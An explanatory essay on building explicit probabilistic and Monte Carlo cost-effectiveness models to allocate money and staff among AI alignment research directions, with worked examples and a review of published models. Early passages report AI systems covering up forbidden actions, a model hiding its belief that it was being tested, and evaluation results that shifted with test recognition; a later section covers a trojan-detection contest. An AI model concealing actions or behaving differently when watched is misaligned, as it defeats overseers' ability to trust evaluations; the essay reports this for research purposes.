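# Using explicit probabilistic models to choose among AI alignment research directions

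## The choice among research directions, and what an explicit model adds

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. They work in several research directions, or agendas, each with its own methods and core assumptions. Many funders of this work want to reduce the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control. Nobody knows how much any one direction will contribute, and a researcher who spends three years on one cannot spend them on another. Most people choosing among directions rely on discussion and experience. A few have tried writing an explicit model, a calculation that estimates the value of a choice from stated assumptions, with probabilities for the uncertain ones.

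One such choice became public on 3 December 2026, when the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced new priorities. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's old long-term aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of these networks by breaking them into components and working out how the components produce behaviour. Over the preceding year, the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

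Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Developers watch for misbehaviour largely by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which may be becoming less effective because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey also argues that translating internal activity into text is going well, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had shown one way to do this translation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of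 LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe its internal states in words and a second copy to rebuild the states from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

Lindsey argues these points without a calculation. The points make a good case that the near-term work is useful, but they don't address how much risk the older agenda might have removed if the team had kept to it, which the comparison also requires.

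Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier, and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that a person can name. It had measured progress by how closely the parts reproduced the original activity, but later concluded that nobody could tell from a given error on that measure what the tool was good for. The team justifies the change by citing such lessons and what its members are comparatively good at.

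### Who divides the money and staff

Interpretability competes with several other research directions. Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise AI systems on work too long or too hard to check directly, usually with help from other AI systems. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do. Adversarial robustness research aims to keep systems reliable when someone designs inputs to make them fail. Power-averseness research aims to train models to avoid acquiring more power than a task requires.

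The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its giving to AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is next, with $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to the field in 2025 but is expected to give $250 million in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses. For instance, Longview's 2026 figure is double the growth of its published total over half a year. The figures also include policy and training. For technical work alone, Coefficient Giving's team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a fellowship programme for alignment researchers. The team's call for proposals that year offered about $40 million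 across 21 research directions, according to the grants directory Granted AI. The call explains why Coefficient Giving chose those directions.

Laboratories divide staff as well as money among research directions. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that works on training methods, evaluation and oversight, and the company has a separate team for interpretability. Individual researchers' choices also collectively affect how many people work on each direction. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists pragmatic interpretability separately from the older goal of reverse engineering. Its *Reverse engineering* entry estimates that this older goal still occupied the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people.

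### Judgment and scores

The most common way to choose is for someone knowledgeable to read the proposals and decide by unaided judgment. Some funders defend this openly. Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individual grantmakers, looks for people with "taste, capacity, dealflow", where dealflow means a supply of good proposals. Its fundraising post, *Regranting in 2026*, cites as evidence a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that got the research organisation Timaeus started. Timaeus grew, merged with another organisation and later won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's worth, because this kind of giving depends on rare hits.

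A success shows only that the grantmakers backed at least one winner. To credit them with the result, one would also need to know how their other grants did and whether Timaeus would have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. Judgment is fast, and it can draw on knowledge that people find hard to put into words, but it leaves little for an outsider, or the grantmaker two years later, to check.

Scoring research directions on importance, neglectedness and tractability gives the judgment some structure. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how little others are doing about it, and tractability is how readily extra work produces progress. According to MATS, the tasks of junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving include writing assessments of this kind, for which they interview outside experts. A panel of experts can also rank directions directly.

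For example, in 2022 Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and a co-author rated twelve problem areas from one to three dots on each of the three criteria. The table below shows six of them. The last two columns, which are not in the original, show what happens when a reader tries to turn the dots into a ranking.

| Problem area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Sum | Product |
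|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| AI research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Transparency (interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Each rating has a reason. Power-averseness got three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people worked on it. Transparency got one dot for neglectedness because it had a large community and plenty of funding. It also got one for tractability because, in Hendrycks's view, researchers in the area had never found a solid approach and had missed their own goals.

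The table is of limited use for deciding between areas, though. Nine of the twelve areas get the top score for importance, so that column hardly separates them. Anomaly detection and moral philosophy tie if one adds the dots but not if one multiplies them. Multiplying has the better justification. Strictly defined, importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, tractability is the percentage points solved for each 1% increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar buys. Their product is the good done per extra dollar, which is what a funder wants to know. But the dots don't keep these units. One more person raises the workforce by 20% on a problem with five people and by 0.5% on a problem with 200, a ratio of forty to one, while the dots can express at most three to one. Hendrycks does not combine the scores and,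 for the sake of diversification, declines to single out one area.

Later events have partly tested interpretability's single dot for tractability. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the retreat from full reverse-engineering "entirely foreseeable", and that retreat supports the low rating. But the same post describes a success. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers suppressed the internal signal for "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8%. Some people also still defend the goal of full reverse-engineering. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports the company Goodfire's claim that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers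 had assumed, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

We can't tell whether one dot was the right rating, because a dot does not specify what would count against it. A 2022 forecast that interpretability had, say, a 20% chance of contributing to the safety audit of a leading model by 2026 could have been checked. This is a modest argument for stating probabilities, however they are then used.

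### A worked choice

In this invented example, a funder has $10 million and proposals for two research directions, each of which needs the whole sum. Direction A has a 50% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Direction B is more ambitious, with a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 0.4 percentage points. Either direction achieves nothing if it fails.

Each description is a probability distribution, which is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100%. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

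- Direction A: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05 percentage points
- Direction B: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04 percentage points

An expected value need not be a possible result. A's is 0.05 percentage points, but A will cut the risk by either 0.1 points or nothing. Expected values put different gambles on one scale, where A ranks higher than B. Cost-effectiveness is expected benefit divided by cost, which is 0.005 percentage points per million dollars for A and 0.004 for B. Dividing by cost doesn't change the ranking here because the costs are equal, but if B needed only $7 million, its cost-effectiveness would be about 0.0057, higher than A's.

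The benefit in the sum should be both marginal and counterfactual. The marginal benefit is what the next $10 million achieves, given what the direction already has. If the first $10 million in a field buys 0.05 points and the second buys 0.02, the average is 0.035, but a funder who arrives second should use 0.02. A famous, well-staffed direction can therefore be excellent on average and a poor place for new money. The counterfactual benefit is the difference between what happens with the funding and what would have happened without it. Say there is a 30% chance that another donor would pay for A anyway, and no chance of that for B. The funder's own contribution to A is then 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 points, less than B's 0.04, so B becomes the better choice. The same is true for any chance above 20%. The Timaeus story also lacks this counterfactual comparison.

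Real proposals have more than two possible outcomes, and their benefits depend on many uncertain quantities. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. The output is still a distribution with an expected value, so proposals can be compared in the same way as A and B.

### What a model is supposed to improve

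Advocates of explicit models claim two benefits, the first of which is better decisions. A funder who thinks of A as safe and B as bold may choose between them by temperament. Multiplying the size of each direction's payoff by its odds of success makes the funder consider both together. The funder might also never have thought about rival donors if the calculation had not included a term for them.

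Writing down the numbers also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two grantmakers, one favoring A and the other B, might argue for an hour about whether ambitious research is worthwhile, then write down their numbers and find that they disagree only about B's chance of success, which one puts at 10% and the other at 15%. At 15%, B is worth 0.06 points and beats A. The two directions tie at 12.5%, so the grantmakers can look for evidence about whether B's chance is above or below that. If both accept 10% for B, they can stop arguing about whether A's chance is 50% or 60%, because A wins either way.

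Around 2017, Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism built a mathematical model of how extra money and people produce progress on AI safety, partly to compare technical research with research on strategy. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Dalton's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, reports that technical projects fitted the model best because their results were easier to track. That fit is not evidence that technical projects are more valuable. The interview also raised the worry that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use a different architecture. In 2026 the strongest systems are still deep neural networks, so a funder who had assigned a high probability to a change of architecture would have steered away from work that turned out to apply.

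Some researchers reject this way of thinking altogether. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of a theory not yet invented. The commenter thought that reasoning about impact drives people away from the curiosity that produces such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. An explicit model cannot settle this disagreement. It can include a long shot such as B, but only if somebody can estimate the chance of success and the size of the benefit. If nobody can, the numbers entered are guesses, and a funder who rejects the project because of them does so without having learned anything about it.

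An explicit model is useful to the funder if it leads to a better choice. If the funder would have picked A anyway, the calculation may reassure the board, but it takes time and doesn't improve the allocation. If the funder was leaning toward B and switches to A, the expected gain is 0.01 percentage points if the inputs are right. But if A's true chance of success is 30% instead of 50%, A is worth only 0.03 points, and the same switch loses 0.01. The funder will probably never find out whether the switch helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the $10 million had gone to the other direction. The evidence has to come from how accurate such probabilities are on questions that do get answers, and from fields where people have made similar calculations and later seen the results.

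## How to build a Monte Carlo model of a research direction

In the example of the two proposals, direction A had a 50% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That 50% covers two events. The researchers have to produce something usable, and then the companies that build AI systems have to adopt it. An expert on the research may know little about how companies decide, so it is better to estimate the two chances separately. Adding the chance that the same thing would have happened without the funder gives this formula:

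benefit = chance of a usable result × chance of adoption × risk reduction if adopted × (1 − chance it would have happened anyway)

The fifth input is the cost. Each input needs a range and a judgment about which values in it are most likely. The ranges below are invented. Their averages match the earlier example, except that there is now an average 15% chance that A would have gone ahead anyway.

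| Input | Range | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable result | 40% to 85% | uniform | 62.5% |
| Chance of adoption | 65% to 95% | uniform | 80% |
| Risk reduction if adopted (percentage points) | 0.00375 to 0.375 | lognormal | 0.1 |
| Chance it would have happened anyway | 0% to 30% | uniform | 15% |
| Cost | $8 million to $12 million | uniform | $10 million |

In a uniform distribution, every value in the range is equally likely. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that could easily be ten times larger or smaller than expected. The range for the risk reduction is a 90% interval, so the true value has a 5% chance of being below it and a 5% chance of being above it.

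The computer draws one value for each input and applies the formula. One draw might have a 55% chance of a usable result, a 90% chance of adoption, a reduction of 0.02 points and a 10% chance that it would have happened anyway, which comes to 0.009 points. The next might have 70%, 75%, 0.3 points and 25%, which comes to 0.118 points.

Over a large number of draws, A's mean benefit is 0.042 points, slightly more than B's 0.04, but A's median benefit is only 0.015. Dividing mean benefit by mean cost gives 0.0042 points per million dollars for A and 0.0040 for B. Yet A is more cost-effective than B in only about 25% of the draws. It is somewhat worse than B in most draws and far better in a few. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should still choose A, though its advantage is small.

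That 25% is misleading because it compares a range for A with a single average for B. If B's chance of success is between 5% and 15%, and its payoff has a 90% interval from 0.015 to 1.5 points, B's mean is still 0.04 but its median is now 0.014. A then beats B in about 51% of draws, so the two directions are practically level.

The chance that one option beats another also depends on what a draw represents. Here each draw gives the expected benefit if those inputs were correct. The computer could also draw whether each project succeeds, so that each draw is one possible outcome. The means would not change, but A would beat B in about 39% of draws, B would beat A in 9%, and neither would achieve anything in the other 52%. Published models often report such probabilities. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* reports a probability of about 84% that food sources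 independent of sunlight are a more cost-effective investment than AI safety. A reader can't interpret such a figure without knowing which kind of draw produced it, and the figure doesn't show how much better the winner is.

The number of draws matters too. With 1,000 draws, the typical random error in A's mean is about 8%, while A's lead over B is only 6%, so a second run could easily reverse the ranking. With 100,000 draws, the error falls below 1%.

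Free tools make these models easy to run. Guesstimate is a web-based spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, and Squiggle is a programming language for probabilistic estimation. Their developer ended major work on both in June 2026, but Gooen (2026) promises in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* to keep them running and reports enough funding for at least four years. Analytica, a visual modelling program now at version 7.0, is still in active development. Lumina Decision Systems offers a free edition of it for models of up to 101 variables.

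### Why a best guess is not enough

If the inputs are independent, multiplying their means by hand also gives 0.042. But people asked for a best guess rarely give the mean. For the risk reduction, someone who thinks in factors of ten would probably give the median, 0.0375 points, which is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. A's benefit would then be 0.016 points, and B would rank well above A.

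The gap between the mean and the median depends on the width of the range. On a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, or 3.29 in all. The top of this range is 100 times the bottom, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the standard deviation, sigma, is 4.6 / 3.29, or about 1.4. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(sigma²/2) times its median, or about 2.7 times here. If the top were only ten times the bottom, sigma would be 0.7 and the mean would be 1.3 times the median.

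Rare, high values account for the difference. The 5% of draws above 0.375 points supply 40% of the mean, while the lower half of the draws supplies 8%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the top of the range, though the person making the estimate has probably thought hardest about the middle. Suppose an expert says that A could not cut the risk by more than one percentage point. Fewer than 1% of the draws exceed that limit, but replacing them with exactly one point lowers A's benefit to 0.039 and puts B ahead.

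### Problems of unknown difficulty

The chance of a usable result is hard to estimate when nobody has solved a similar problem. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to estimate it with very little knowledge. Suppose a problem is completely solved once total spending reaches some amount D, and not at all before then. We don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, but we might accept that it is between D1 and D2 and equally likely to be in any order of magnitude between them.

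On a logarithmic scale, the probability is then a flat box from D1 to D2. The chance that the problem has been solved by the time spending reaches R is the fraction of the box to the left of R:

chance of success by R = ln(R/D1) / ln(D2/D1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The chance rises with the logarithm of R, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance. The slope of this curve is the chance that one more dollar solves the problem, 1 / (R × ln(D2/D1)). If a solution is worth V, an extra dollar is worth V / (R × ln(D2/D1)).

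Suppose the difficulty is between $10 million and $10 billion, a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9. Spending $100 million gives a one-in-three chance of success, and each further doubling adds 10 percentage points. Increasing spending from $100 million to $110 million adds about 1.4 points. If a solution would cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, that extra $10 million reduces the risk by about 0.04 points, about the same as A or B. Once the field has spent $1 billion, another $10 million adds only about 0.14 points to the chance of success, a tenth as much.

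These figures apply before the work begins. If the first $100 million has already failed, the problem must need more than that, and the probability assigned to the cheaper third of the range moves to the rest. The chance that the next $10 million solves the problem then rises from 1.4% to about 2.1%, because the original figure included the possibility that the problem would already be solved and the extra money would add nothing. Cotton-Barratt warns that people often learn more than the fact that the work failed. If researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution, the next dollar's chance of finishing the job immediately is close to zero, although it may still bring the solution closer.

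The log-uniform distribution is crude, but Cotton-Barratt estimates that in its central range it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. The Pareto distribution, an alternative, also makes the next dollar's chance of success inversely proportional to what others have already spent. Widening the log-uniform range from three orders of magnitude to six only halves the value of a dollar.

finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, uses the same model to show what goes wrong without a range. A funder who is sure the problem needs $105 million, and sees others committing $100 million, will think that an extra $10 million makes all the difference between failure and success. With the range above, it has a 1.4% chance of doing so. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can also go the other way. A funder who is sure the problem needs $500 million will think the same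 $10 million is worthless, when it too has a 1.4% chance.

A research direction such as interpretability contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field should also show roughly logarithmic returns, provided that its problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. In one simulation, researchers worked on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. An extra unit of effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, close to the one-fifth that logarithmic returns would imply. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, when few problems were left, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with the implied factor of two. The logarithmic approximation is therefore less accurate near the end of a field, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to be less accurate near the beginning too.

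Some evidence from real research supports logarithmic returns. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, points out that mathematicians had been proving a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. This evidence comes from only one field, and conjectures are unusually clear-cut problems. A commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use until one knows something about the problem, and I think that is about right.

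### When returns are not logarithmic

The commenter's example was the COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but everyone could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve nothing, because the money could not pay for distribution to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. A known minimum cost like this puts a threshold in the curve. An alignment method that can only be tested by training a very large model also has a minimum cost, and a grant below it buys little unless others make up the rest.

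Some work also has to happen in sequence. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares deep research to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish one storey before they start the next. If a direction needs four year-long experiments, and each depends on the results of the last, doubling the budget in the first year will not produce the answer in two years. The model should give such a project a minimum duration. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others in the essay, and the examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

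*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt's short guide to the method, points out that doubling a field's budget does not bring in twice as many equally good people. If it brings in only 50% more effective effort, doubling the budget in the example above adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of success, rather than the 10 the formula gives. R should therefore measure effective effort, and the analyst needs a separate estimate of how much effort a dollar buys.

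Lastly, researchers may have no plan of attack. The formula assumes that the problem is solvable and that current spending is already inside the plausible range. Kwa gives teleportation as a case where neither is clear, because nobody knows whether physics permits it or where to begin working on it. For an alignment agenda with no known first step, a funder should multiply the result by the probability that the problem is solvable, or start the range well above what the field has spent.

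### Timing

So far, the model has given a result in ten years the same value as a result next year. Economists usually discount later benefits because money can earn interest. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year first. Waiting earns perhaps 3%, while acting now gives some chance of having the solution a year sooner.

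For problems that somebody will eventually solve, the main benefit is getting the solution earlier. Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion, assuming that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends the equivalent of $5 billion a year looking for it, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. An extra dollar of spending is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22.

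Alignment research often has a deadline. A method for controlling dangerous AI systems is worth little if it arrives after the systems it was meant to control. One way to model this is to draw the year when such systems arrive in each run, and to set the benefit to zero if the research finishes later. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a result that takes three years has a 73% chance of being in time, and one that takes six years has a 53% chance. If direction A takes three years and direction B takes six, A's benefit falls from 0.042 to 0.031 points and B's from 0.04 to 0.021. If both would otherwise take the same time, a seven-month delay to A would erase its lead.

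A near deadline also changes which work is worth doing. The Future of Life Institute's interview with Cotton-Barratt suggested that with five years left, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent, while thirty years would leave room for theory. Ord argued in 2014 that people see distant problems poorly, so specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. At the time, the median expert in a survey put a 50% chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to building up the field and working out its direction. He added a correction from Cotton-Barratt that each person's work counts for more if the deadline turns out to be early, because few people will have worked on the problem.

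Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned that correction into a model with three ratios. It compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, and these were the medians:

- The early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
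- Work on the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
- The late case would eventually receive 10 times as much work, so under logarithmic returns an extra unit of work on the early case did 10 times as much good.

The product is 3.3, so work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much. Expectations have since moved a long way toward early arrival, which raises the first ratio, but opinions still vary widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that the evidence cannot establish a precise date and that plans should allow for this uncertainty. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that August, Ord said that work for early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but favoured a balanced portfolio.

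Deadlines also affect how a laboratory should spread its effort over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares giving safety research a constant share of a developer's computing power with giving it a larger share at the start. Across the model's variations, the larger early share lowered the probability of catastrophe by between 0.53 and 8.54 percentage points. All the variations rely on one judgment about how productive safety research is, that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

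### Finding the inputs that decide the ranking

A sensitivity analysis shows which of these guesses matter. The simplest kind keeps all but one input at its mean and changes that one until A and B tie. The table does this for A, leaving aside the deadline and holding B's benefit at 0.04 points per $10 million. The last column shows A's benefit per $10 million as each input goes from the worst end of its range to the best.

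| Input | Mean | Tie with B | A's benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable result | 62.5% | 59% | 0.027 to 0.058 |
| Chance of adoption | 80% | 75% | 0.034 to 0.050 |
| Risk reduction if adopted | 0.1 points | 0.094 points | 0.0016 to 0.16 |
| Chance it would have happened anyway | 15% | 20% | 0.035 to 0.050 |
| Cost | $10 million | $10.6 million | 0.035 to 0.053 |

A small change to any one of the five inputs, within its range, can reverse the ranking, so the funder should not treat A's lead as meaningful. The risk reduction contributes the most uncertainty. Varying it across its range changes the answer by a factor of 100, while none of the other inputs changes it by much more than a factor of two. Arguing about whether the adoption rate is 75% or 85% is a poor use of time while the risk reduction is this uncertain.

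Changing one input at a time can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. Lowering either the chance of a usable result to 60% or the chance of adoption to 77% leaves A ahead, but lowering both puts B ahead. Inputs often move together, since a person who is too optimistic about the research may also be too optimistic about its adoption.

We can apply the same test to the 2015 comparison of early and late AI, because Cotton-Barratt published the individual estimates. Using the lowest estimate of the probability of early arrival, 0.17, changes the answer from 3.3 to 2.6, and using the lowest estimate of relevance, 0.5, changes it to 1.1. Early work stays ahead in both cases. But the five estimates of how much more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 changes the answer to 0.46, which favours late work by about two to one. Late work comes out ahead whenever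 this estimate is below about three, so it was the estimate most worth improving.

Cotton-Barratt also tried changing the structure of the model. The first version assumed that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The second assumed that today's work attracts proportionally more later work, so that a 1% increase now remains a 1% increase until the deadline. With the median estimates, this change reduced the answer from 3.3 to 0.66, making late work look better than early work. Varying the first version's inputs could not have revealed this, because they did not include the effect of today's work on later work.

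## Published cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work

Few people have published cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work. Most of these models compare training programmes, events or whole causes, so a funder cannot use them to choose between interpretability and scalable oversight. Some include assumptions about how much different research topics are worth, and those assumptions have large effects on the results.

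The Center for AI Safety has published the most detailed models. In July 2023 it released the code and results for its models of seven programmes that try to bring people into AI safety research or change what researchers work on. Three of the programmes were for professionals and four were for students. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes the student programmes. The Center's analysts wanted the models to support its decisions without determining them.

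### A unit for research

The analysts measured each programme's effect on the amount of research, rather than on the risk of a catastrophe, because estimating the effect on risk requires strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. Their unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The work is done now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. A year counts for more if the researcher is more capable or the topic is more relevant, and for less if the work is done later.

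For each participant, the formula is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over the 60 years after the programme starts. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of this type of researcher's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

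The analysts began with a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 research scientists. Without it, the scientists would all work for 60 years on topics irrelevant to safety. The programme raises the average relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01, as if each spent 1% of the time on adversarial robustness. Every other term in the model equals one, so each scientist produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs and the programme produces 60, or 600 per $1 million.

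### Three programmes at a conference

The three professional programmes took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was a social event that cost $5,200. Another was a $110,000 research workshop, with most of the money going to prizes. The third was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a $65,000 competition to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a trigger. The table shows how the estimates, in QARYs per $1 million, changed as the analysts replaced simple assumptions with more realistic ones.

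| Assumptions added | Social | Workshop | Trojan challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Ability and relevance | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

In the first row, each participant still produces 0.6 QARYs. The social is far more cost-effective because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge.

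The second row gives a professor a scientist-equivalence of 10, a scientist 1, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1, so one professor counts as much as 100 engineers. With these weights, the scores of the social and the workshop doubled because they drew many professors, while the challenge's score fell by more than half because it drew many engineers.

For the third row, the analysts kept everyone's ability at the average and estimated how each programme changed the relevance of participants' research. They gave trojan research a relevance of 10. They assumed that before the challenge, the scientists, professors and students who entered had a 50% chance of working on trojans and a 50% chance of working on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that 2% of participants' research moved to trojans afterwards, which raised the average by 0.1 to 5.15, ten times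 the rise in the simple programme. The assumed long-term rises for the three programmes were all between about 0.05 and 0.1, so their scores went up by similar factors.

Every score in the last row is lower by a factor of about 14, mostly because the analysts valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today. At that rate, 60 equal years of research are worth only 4.5 years done now, so discounting alone reduces the scores 13-fold. All three programmes aim to change research immediately, so the discount hardly affects their ranking.

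The social's score is hard to believe. It implies 150 QARYs, or almost half a research year per attendee, and the analysts counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee. One reader worked through the code and was surprised to find that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research by a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257.

Another reader asked where the estimated changes in research came from. The analysts had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied the Center's relevance weights. They argued that the ranking did not depend much on these answers, because the assumed effects on relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. Their argument holds for the numbers they entered, but nobody had measured the effects.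 If the social changed people's research by a ninth as much as they assumed, it would be only as cost-effective as the workshop.

The averages are also a poor guide to where to put the next dollar. The social could not have used another $100,000. For the workshop, the analysts modelled a version with $75,000 less in prizes, which would still produce 250 of the 360 QARYs. The last $75,000 therefore adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

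### Where the research direction enters

These models represent a funder's choice among research directions as a relevance weight. The Center set the weight at 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for trojans and 100 for power aversion, meaning that it would trade ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on trojans. If two grants differ only in topic, and one topic has ten times the weight, the estimated value of that grant will be ten times as high. The Center chose this ratio as an input, so the model's result is not evidence for it.

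A hypothetical prize for power aversion research shows how strongly the estimates depend on the relevance weights, which are 100 for power aversion and 10 for trojans. The prize copies the Trojan Detection Challenge but offers $15,000 less in prizes, for a total cost of $50,000. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge, and its cost-effectiveness is 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390. The benefit is 19 times as large, although the weight is only ten times as large, probably because many entrants to the trojan challenge already worked on trojans. Moving 2% of their research from an average relevance of 5.05 to 10 adds 0.1, while moving it from 5.05 to 100 adds 1.9. If power aversion had the same weight as trojans, the prize's only advantage would be its lower cost, and it would produce at most about 520 QARYs per $1 million.

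The weights are at least clearer than the dots Hendrycks and a co-author used a year earlier. Multiplying those dots gives power-averseness three times the score of adversarial robustness, while the Center weights it 100 times as heavily. Someone who disagrees with a weight can now replace it with their own and rerun the model. The analysts acknowledged that plausible views about relevance could change the final impact by a factor of more than 1,000. They called for future evaluations to compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

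### Students or professionals

The discount rate matters much more when a funder compares programmes that produce research at different times. The four student programmes were the Atlas Fellowship (a $9 million programme for high school students), a summer course for undergraduates, a student group at a leading university, and research stipends for undergraduates. The table shows their scores, in QARYs per $1 million, before and after the analysts adjusted for the time discount, productivity and people leaving AI.

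| Programme | Before | After | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 18,000 | 340 | 53 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 5,500 | 390 | 14 |
| Student group | 2,800 | 140 | 20 |
| Summer course | 1,000 | 19 | 53 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 340 | 4.7 | 72 |

The stipends looked more than three times as cost-effective as the trojan challenge before the last adjustments, and slightly less cost-effective afterwards. The estimate for the Atlas Fellowship fell the most because its participants were the youngest and would start research last. The estimate for the student group fell much less because the group included PhD students, who would start soon.

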